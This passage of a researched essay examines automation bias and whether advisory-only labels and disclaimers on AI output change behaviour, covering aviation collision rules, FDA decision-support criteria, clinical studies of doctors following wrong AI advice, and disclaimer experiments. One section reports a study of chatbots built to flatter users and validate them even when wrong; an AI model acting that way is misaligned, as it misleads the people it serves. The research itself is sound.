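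The danger was already known. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, describes how two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided in January 2001. TCAS had given both crews correct advisories, but a trainee controller gave one of them a conflicting order. The pilots saw each other in time. Albright writes that US rules already required pilots to follow TCAS in such a conflict, but the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global standards, did not address it. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that ICAO's rules were ambiguous and that national regulators and manufacturers had therefore interpreted them differently.

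### Taking the choice away

MiGFlug reports that ICAO amended its rules in November 2003 so that a resolution advisory takes precedence over an air traffic control instruction. The BFU and Japanese investigators had both asked for this change. ICAO could instead have added another caveat advising crews to weigh the two carefully.

The pilots had little to gain from discretion in those 36 seconds. The two advisories worked only as a pair, with one aircraft climbing and the other descending, so either crew could defeat the system by using its own judgement. The controller was also poorly placed to overrule the system, because the Boeing's crew did not report its descent to Zurich until 23 seconds after the advisory, when 13 seconds remained.

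The new rule does not prevent over-reliance. A crew that always follows TCAS will also follow it when it is wrong, and regulators accept that risk because they expect hurried human overrides to cause more collisions. Bainbridge had similarly argued that when a plant failure develops within seconds and a person has no time to work out what is happening, the response must be automatic.

A false fire warning differs from a collision warning because the pilot has five other indicators and usually has time to check them. A face match is more like the fire warning, because the detective has time to look for independent evidence. A rule that took away the detective's discretion would therefore have to do the opposite of ICAO's and forbid an arrest until such evidence exists. Detroit partly does this by banning arrests based only on a match and a lineup.

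## What happens when a doctor must make the final decision?

Doctors are better placed than most people to overrule an AI system. They train for years to read the same evidence, and they can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. An advisory-only rule should therefore be most likely to work in a hospital.

Medical software gives advice in three main forms. It may mark a suspicious spot on an X-ray or on live video of the bowel. It may suggest a diagnosis or treatment, as a chatbot does when a doctor types in a patient's symptoms. Or it may interrupt with an alert, such as when a doctor prescribes two drugs that are dangerous together. In each case the doctor is supposed to decide. AHRQ, the US government agency that researches healthcare quality, warns that this arrangement assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

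### The FDA's independent-review test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software made for health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions for the exemption, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
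2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a professional recommendations, but does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The fourth condition requires more than a warning like the one on Robert Williams's match report. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what information the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the output identify any missing or unexpected patient data.

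The FDA gives automation bias as a reason for the fourth condition. It warns that the bias can cause errors of commission and omission, and that it grows when doctors have no time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore cannot meet this condition. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from ordinary test results, but it would regulate one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours.

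The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued the current version on January 29, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the January 6 revision moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth. The FDA kept its overall approach and still did not explain when a decision counts as urgent.

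The test concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, so a developer can pass it without showing that doctors actually review anything. The FDA says only that developers may need to test with users "in some cases". It also does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A doctor can accept a single recommendation with less thought than it takes to choose from a list.

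### Heart traces and mammograms

Software that analyzes images or heart traces fails the first condition, so the FDA regulates it as a device even if doctors can easily check its output. Most of the older research on doctors' reliance is about this kind of software.

Machines that record heart traces often print an interpretation beside them. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 patients in Swedish primary care for whom the machine had reported one of these two abnormal heart rhythms. The machine was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors corrected 53 of these errors but missed the other 36, or 40 percent, even though they could check the trace, and 12 patients received unnecessary drugs to prevent blood clots. Because the study used old patient records, it cannot show how many mistakes the same doctors would have made without the computer.

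In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. Doctors had originally passed all of them as clear, but 31 of the patients later developed cancer. With software that marked suspicious spots, the radiologists caught these cancers in 42 percent of readings, up from 32 percent without it. They also recalled healthy women for further tests in 24 percent of readings, up from 17 percent.

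In total, the software led to 58 more correct readings of cancers and 118 more false alarms, or about two false alarms for each extra correct reading. But a quarter of the women in the test had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. Among 1,000 women of whom ten had cancer, radiologists who behaved the same way would find about one more cancer with the software and recall about 69 more healthy women.

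Averages can also hide which doctors benefit. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without software that marks possible cancers, taking into account how hard each cancer was to spot and how skilled each reader was. The software slightly helped the less skilled majority with the easier cancers, but the six best readers missed more of the difficult ones when they used it. One possible reason is that readers may treat an unmarked image as cleared. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*, had studied this danger using cancers that the software failed to mark.

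In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. For each mammogram, they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had invented these ratings. The first ten invented ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

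| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well with good advice. When the advice was bad, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. The table compares only good and bad advice, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done alone. Also, a product that was wrong on 30 percent of mammograms would probably not stay in use for long.

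### Doctors who receive faulty chatbot advice

A chatbot can give a doctor a whole argument for a diagnosis, whereas older software gave a mark or a category. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that argument is wrong. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references.

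Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Other doctors, who did not know which group each participant belonged to, then scored the reasoning.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

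The gap in correct diagnoses is 14.4 percentage points across all six cases. If the errors affected diagnoses only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 29 points. Only about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

These doctors had far more preparation than a label gives. They had studied AI's weaknesses, did not have to use the chatbot, and had other references to check it against. But the trial was small, and a chatbot that is wrong in half of all cases is much worse than the real one. Every participant also had access to AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether the faulty advice was worse than no advice.

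AI advice may influence doctors less in a working clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, which the researchers took as evidence that the doctors had not simply copied the chatbot. This result is reassuring about routine cases, but it does not contradict Qazi and colleagues, because this method would struggle to detect a few cases where doctors followed the chatbot's errors among many sound notes.

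### When doctors check the machine's sources

The FDA's fourth condition rests on the idea that doctors will judge a recommendation better if they can see the basis for it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this idea in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers a question and cites what it found.

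Forty-six doctors in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers with sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The doctors changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones, so CORA did more good than harm unless each new error mattered almost five times as much as each correction.

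The researchers then looked at the cases in which only one of the two, doctor or machine, had been right:

| | CORA right, doctor at first wrong: doctor switched | CORA wrong, doctor at first right: doctor held firm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doctor thought a source supported CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Doctor thought no source supported CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Sources helped the doctors accept good advice. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, about two-thirds of the doctors who had been right gave up their own answer. The researchers made the doctors rate every source, so they did check the sources, and checking misled them.

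The reason is that CORA chose the sources, so a passage that appears to support its answer is not independent evidence. Photo lineups have a similar problem when a face search chooses the suspect. Searching a different textbook would give the doctor a better test.

The numbers in the right-hand column are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive sources at random. Some doctors may already have been leaning towards CORA's answer and so judged its sources generously. However, *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues that points the same way with a different kind of explanation. Biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the effect.

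### Doctors who ignore the computer

Clinicians also often reject machines' advice. Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, found that software helped radiologists make fewer mistakes in reading mammograms, but the radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of its prompts.

Ignoring most prompts can be sensible. In the test with 19 radiologists, only 18 of the software's 340 marks on the mammograms were on cancers, and it marked something in 82 percent of the healthy cases. A radiologist who investigated every mark would have wasted nearly all of that effort, but dismissing them all would have meant ignoring the 18 marks on cancers.

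This explains how a hospital's staff, or even a single doctor, can rely too much on one system and too little on another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's prescribing system gives 100 drug alerts a day, of which five are important, while its heart-trace machine is right nine times out of ten. Staff will learn to dismiss the alerts and accept the readings. Both habits give the right result at least 90 percent of the time, but they fail when an alert is important or a reading is wrong, which is when the hospital wants a human to decide.

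An advisory-only label addresses just one of these habits. Reminding doctors that a drug alert is only advice gives them another reason to dismiss it. Fewer, more accurate alerts would make each one worth reading, but staff would also be more likely to accept the occasional wrong one.

Both failures can also occur with a single machine, as they did in the face-matching experiments. The doctors who used CORA rejected its correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong, and gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. Both failure rates were about 35 percent.

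### Does reliance wear away the skill to check?

Doctors can overrule software only if they can still do the job without it. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators lose skills they no longer practise, and researchers have tested whether this happens in medicine mainly in colonoscopy.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can flag possible growths on the video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points.

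Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors performed without AI after they had started using it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. In the three months before its introduction, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 percent of examinations without AI and 25.3 percent of those with it, so even with AI the rate was no better than before.

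This would be a serious loss if AI caused it, but the study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Results also fell most at the centres that had done best beforehand, which could partly be a return to their normal level after an unusually good spell.

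The decline was also surprisingly fast. The doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise an adenoma. They may have paid less attention instead. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI might make doctors less motivated and focused when they work without it, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI.

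Critics replied in the same journal. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argued that when a machine reliably looks for growths, doctors may shift their effort to other parts of the job, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel. They called this "skill reallocation" and considered it dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the machine is absent or wrong. They recommended regular practice with the AI off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their own study was "hypothesis-generating" and called for proper trials.

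A larger study has since failed to find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
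|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither they nor the experienced doctors were reliably better or worse than at the start. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times their odds before, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, which falls outside that range.

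The two studies used different software and counted different growths, so both results could be correct. Some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors also did fewer than 30 examinations after the AI was gone. Still, the Norwegian results make it hard to treat loss of skill as an established effect of using AI. Beginners may even gain skill from it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later performed better on quality measures.

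The benefit to patients of the AI itself is less clear than the 20 trials suggest. ReachMD reports on a randomised trial of 914 patients in German private practices, in which AI did not significantly raise experienced doctors' adenoma detection rate. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that AI also leads doctors to remove 39 percent more hyperplastic polyps, which adds costs and anxiety without preventing cancer.

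### When the AI does better alone

In several trials of chatbots, doctors' judgement did not improve the result, although the rule that a doctor decides assumes it will. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors up to six written cases. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

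The AI in that trial diagnosed better than the doctors, but having access to it barely helped them. Doctors benefited more in later trials. *AI Consilium* reports that doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care in a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own view. Doctors using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

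Medical Economics describes a 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* that draws on a review of 52 clinical studies with a similar result. The essay attributes this to algorithm aversion, people's tendency to override a machine even after learning it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors.

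The experiment with CORA shows how much is at stake in both directions. The counts that Chanda and colleagues published make it possible to work out how other ways of dividing the decision would have performed on the same 736 answers:

| Who decides | Correct answers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doctor alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Doctor after seeing CORA's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |
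| A perfect judge of when to follow each | 692 | 94.0% |

The doctors would have made 36 fewer mistakes if they had adopted every one of CORA's answers instead of using their own judgement. CORA was right and the doctor wrong in 171 cases, while the reverse was true in 48. Telling these doctors to treat the output only as advice would have done harm if it had made them trust themselves more.

The doctors still had knowledge that CORA lacked. Those 48 cases are the difference between 87.5 and 94 percent, and always deferring to CORA would lose them. But a doctor who disagrees with CORA does not know which of them is right. As the software improves, disagreements in which the doctor is right will become rarer and harder to pick out. CORA ran on a fairly weak model in this experiment. GPT-5, the strongest model that Chanda and colleagues tried, got about 93 percent of a larger set of such questions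 right.

Written cases favour the machine, however, because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. In a consultation the doctor does that work, and may notice that the patient is confused, frightened or leaving something out. A high score on written cases is a good reason to defer to the machine on the interpretation of known facts, but a weaker one when the facts are incomplete.

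A count of right answers also treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan as equal mistakes. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that measures such as trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task often fail to show when the AI is useful to clinicians. A hospital could reasonably let software decide where it is more accurate than doctors and its errors are mild, and require a doctor's independent judgement where one wrong answer could kill, a distinction that a single label on every output cannot make.

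## Do disclaimers on AI output change what people do?

The arrest record and the cockpit experiments can't show how many mistakes a label prevents, because they have no comparison group without a label. Chatbots are easier to study because researchers can show two groups the same advice, add a disclaimer for one of them, and see whether the groups behave differently.

Most of these disclaimers are milder than a police label, because they warn that the AI can be wrong but do not require the reader to find other evidence. Some of the experiments measure what people believe about the AI, others what they intend to do, and others what they actually do.

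### Notices that appear on every answer

ChatGPT has carried the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases, each written to make two diagnoses plausible, and chose one diagnosis per case. The student then saw an argument for the other diagnosis, supposedly from ChatGPT, and could switch. Students switched 15.3 percent of the time without the notice and 15.9 percent with it.

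This tests what students did, but not very sensitively. They took so little of the advice that a warning could hardly reduce their reliance on it, as Kıyak and colleagues point out. The margin of error is also wide enough that the notice could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. Both diagnoses were plausible, so a student who switched had not necessarily made a mistake.

The same notice did no better in a test of belief. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) divided 603 US adults into six groups. Several groups read a one-sided ChatGPT article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up helping everyone, and one of these groups saw the notice afterwards. All participants later rated how far they agreed with statements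 about the theory. The notice had no detectable effect on those ratings or on people's trust in AI-generated information, but with only about 100 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a more encouraging result. Its 400 US participants answered two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then answered again, with a small bonus for being right. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common.

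For one group, each piece of advice ended with "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", because the chatbot might not know the full context. A second group saw the model's least certain words highlighted. A third saw advice that implied an answer without stating it. The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from a person's first answer:

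| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer implied, not stated | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people followed right and wrong advice equally often. Highlighting and implied answers made people follow wrong advice less often, but they seem to have followed right advice less often too. With the disclaimer, people followed wrong advice less often and right advice at least as often. Only the disclaimer's ratio was reliably better than the ratio for plain advice.

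Nothing tested, including the disclaimer, reliably improved the ratio for the bean estimates. When the advice left out the final number, people became much less likely to move towards a helpful estimate (67 percent, down from 91). The results may differ between the tasks because a logic question contains everything needed to check the advice, so people can act on a reminder to verify, but they can't count beans hidden behind other beans.

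The disclaimer's success could also be luck. Bo and colleagues compared this ratio with the ratio for plain advice 12 times, across three interventions and several ways of scoring the bean estimates, and only one comparison was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the interventions had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46 percent chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹²). The disclaimer group's final answers were not reliably more accurate, either. But Bo and colleagues cite an earlier classroom study with a similar result, in which a simple disclaimer made students less likely to follow a language model's wrong guidance.

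*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors and concludes that general warnings show "the weakest and most mixed effects". That conclusion rests on the three experiments above, the only ones of the 18 that tested a general warning, so it adds no separate evidence. The review also cites Bo and colleagues' experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, but doesn't mention that the disclaimer did change behaviour on the logic questions. Two null results and one fragile positive result make it reasonable to expect little from a standing notice, but they don't prove that it never works.

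### Warnings that change opinions more than decisions

A stronger warning can lower people's opinion of an AI system without changing their decisions much. The largest test of this concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter people and agree with them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real dispute from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified.

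Three of the four groups saw a banner above the whole conversation. The mildest read, "This chatbot is AI, not human." A stronger one read, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest repeated that warning and added that such flattery had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner, which resembles what some lawmakers have proposed, had no detectable effect on anything. The table gives the effects of the other two, compared with no banner, in standard deviations:

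| | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in having been right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The effects in the first three rows are statistically reliable and those in the last two are not. So people who read the warnings thought a little less of the chatbot, but there is no reliable evidence that they became less sure of themselves or more willing to apologise.

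The title's "but not its influence" is somewhat too strong. People's belief in having been right fell almost as much as their view of the chatbot's objectivity, and the margin of error allows a fall of up to 0.2. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. For the two warnings about flattery, their results rule out an improvement of that size only for the longer warning's effect on willingness to repair the relationship. The warnings therefore seem to have had at most a small influence on how participants judged themselves. The study also recorded only what participants intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

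The flattery may have worked despite the warning because participants felt just as understood and validated with the banner as without it, and because people tend to think they are harder to fool than others. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju, in which warnings did not stop flattering AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

Spearing and colleagues found a similar gap without any flattery. Before reading the economics article, one group read a 174-word passage on why AI systems produce biased or false claims. The passage lowered trust in AI-generated information in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. In a second experiment, a correction of the article's specific claims reduced its influence, and the correction and the passage together eliminated it. People seem to discount a claim more easily when they know what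 is wrong with it than when they know only that its source is unreliable.

People's intentions to check AI output are easier to change. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot answering two questions, one about travel or services and one about poor sleep. Half of them also saw a short panel under each answer, with generic source labels, such as "authoritative source A", above the panel. The panel warned that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for the reader's circumstances, and recommended authoritative sources and professional advice.

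People who saw these additions reported a stronger intention to check the answer than those who didn't (4.72 versus 4.41 on a seven-point scale), but were about as willing to rely on it (4.97 versus 5.03). As a small test of behavior, the researchers placed an optional panel of source information below the survey questions. Of the 100 people who had seen the warning, 42 opened the panel, compared with 27 of the 100 who hadn't. After adjustment for education, age and other factors, this difference could be due to chance.

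The chatbot's answers in that study contained no mistakes, so relying on them less would not have been an improvement. The source labels did not lead to real sources. The study is useful mainly because it tests older people, whom few such experiments include, and it suggests that they can read such a warning without finding the screen harder to use.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues that AI disclaimers create overconfidence in high-stakes decisions. Todkar asked 52 people, most of them young and highly educated, to rate short paragraphs about finance, health or AI. Some had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. On the paragraphs about AI, the disclaimer warned that the information "may be inaccurate or incomplete".

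The study's method cannot support that claim. The claim rests on written comments by some participants, including one who felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. The results compare trust across subjects and writing styles, but not between paragraphs with and without a disclaimer, and participants made no decisions. The question about how much the disclaimer had influenced them also worked badly, because on a scale from 1 to 5 they gave an average of 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 when it was in bold.

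The better evidence so far suggests that admitting fallibility lowers trust. Explicit warnings did so in Ibrahim and colleagues' much larger experiment, and the older adults who saw the warning panel also rated the chatbot as slightly less trustworthy. Some readers may well take such an admission as a sign of honesty, though, and this deserves a proper experiment.

### Caveats on particular answers

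A chatbot can also express doubt about some answers and not others. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, four of which were wrong. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

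People agreed with the AI 80.9 percent of the time when it never expressed doubt and 74.8 percent of the time when it sometimes expressed doubt in the first person. Their accuracy rose from 63.9 to 72.8 percent. When the AI expressed doubt impersonally, agreement also fell and accuracy also rose, but chance could explain both changes.

The caveats helped mainly on questions where the AI was wrong:

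| Participants' correct answers | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| No access to the AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answers without a caveat | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answers with a caveat | 89% | 52% |

The caveat reduced over-reliance but did not remove it. People who saw the AI's answer with a caveat still did worse on these questions than people who never saw the answer.

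The improvement is surprising because Kim and colleagues placed the caveats at random, so a caveat gave no clue to whether an answer was right. Yet participants in the first-person group were 8 points more accurate with a caveat than without one when the AI was wrong, and only 3 points less accurate when it was right. The most likely explanation is that the caveats prompted people to check the answers. Participants in that group reported doing their own internet search for 34 percent of the answers with a caveat and 23 percent of those without. The researchers did not plan the comparison of right and wrong answers in advance, so it needs repeating.

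A caveat could do much more if it appeared mostly on wrong answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system gives 100 answers and 10 are wrong. A standing notice appears on all 100. A case-specific caveat appears on 7 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Probability that an answer is wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standing notice | 10 | 90 | 10% |
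| Case-specific caveat | 7 | 9 | 44% |
| No case-specific caveat | 3 | 81 | 4% |

The two differ in their likelihood ratios, the measure used earlier to weigh a witness's pick. A standing notice is as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one, so its ratio is 1 and it doesn't change the odds of an error. The caveat appears on 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, so its ratio is 7. A person with time to check 16 answers would find 7 of the 10 mistakes by checking those with a caveat, but only 1.6 on average by picking 16 at random.

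A standing notice can still inform a reader who thinks the machine never errs. Once that reader knows that about one answer in ten is wrong, they learn nothing from seeing the notice again. The red warning on Robert Williams's match report was a standing notice. The report could have included a case-specific caveat that the search missed his newer licence photograph.

Case-specific caveats depend on the machine's ability to recognise its own weak answers, which has been a problem for language models. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes expressions of uncertainty as "plagued by poor model calibration", meaning that the doubt a model expresses does not match how often it is wrong. Readers may also take the absence of a caveat as reassurance. One of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote, "If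 the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." In the invented example, such a reader would accept the three wrong answers that had no caveat.

Better calibration appears to help. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Steyvers and others in which matching a model's wording to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between how accurate people thought the model was and how accurate it was.

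A notice can also describe the kinds of cases where a system tends to fail, without assessing any single answer. The review cites an experiment by Cabrera and others in which such descriptions helped people catch errors in three tasks. A face recognition report could warn that matches from small or blurred images are often wrong, though none of these studies tested that.

### From noticing a warning to acting on it

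Todkar summarises general research on warnings, in which the first step is noticing a warning, the second is understanding it and the third is complying with it. The first two are also among the conditions set out earlier for labels. People may read and understand a warning but discount it because the message around it seems useful or authoritative.

In a study by Yu and colleagues, 75 of the 100 people who saw source labels reported noticing a prompt about sources, as did 15 of the 100 whose screenshots had none. At least a quarter of those shown the prompt therefore missed it, even though they had little to do but look at the screen. Going by the raw numbers, the new interface led about 15 more people in every 100 to open the source panel, which took a single tap.

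Compliance is hard to measure by asking people. Kim and colleagues' participants said they had relied on their own reading of the AI's linked sources for 64 to 72 percent of questions, depending on the group, but the computer recorded a click on a link for only 31 to 35 percent. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant said it was enough for a link's title to give the same answer as the AI. An institution that asks its staff whether they verify AI output could get similarly inflated answers.

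People do not always act on their doubts, either. Liu and colleagues planted false information in a language model's responses while 77 people used the model for quizzes, summaries and travel plans. According to Blanchard and colleagues, one characteristic of the people who over-relied most was accepting false information despite hesitating over it.

Habituation, the gradual loss of response to a repeated warning, is the main reason to doubt that the modest benefits in these experiments would last. Bo and colleagues' participants saw four pieces of advice in about ten minutes, and the researchers warn that a fixed disclaimer may stop working over time. They suggest varying the wording or showing the disclaimer only where errors are common. Kim and colleagues' experiment took about 20 minutes, and Ibrahim and colleagues' participants had one conversation each, so none of these studies can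 show how people respond to a notice after more than a year.

Todkar reports signs of "banner blindness", in which people stop seeing a familiar notice, based on influence scores of 3.11 with a banner above the AI paragraphs and 3.12 with no disclaimer. A difference of 0.01 on a five-point scale means nothing. It is still reasonable to worry that a detective who sees the same warning on every match report will stop noticing it, but these experiments did not measure that.

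### The decline of medical disclaimers

Disclaimers became less common in chatbots' medical answers while researchers were testing their effects. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it made clear that the AI was not a medical professional or could not replace one.

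| Year of the models' release | Answers to medical questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---:|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the trend is clear. Two of the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, gave no disclaimers. Across all years, disclaimers were rarest on questions about medication safety and drug interactions (2.5 percent), where a wrong answer can do immediate harm.

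For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of AI outputs with a disclaimer fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure does not match their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave a disclaimer with 69 percent of chest X-rays and about 26 percent of mammograms and skin images. The average across the four 2025 models is about 10 percent, still well below the 2023 rate.

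The count also excludes advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful to a patient than a reminder that the chatbot has no medical licence. It omits the standing notices that an app may show beside the chat, because the researchers accessed the models through a programming interface, which does not display them. The tests ended in April 2025, and companies have released many newer models since.

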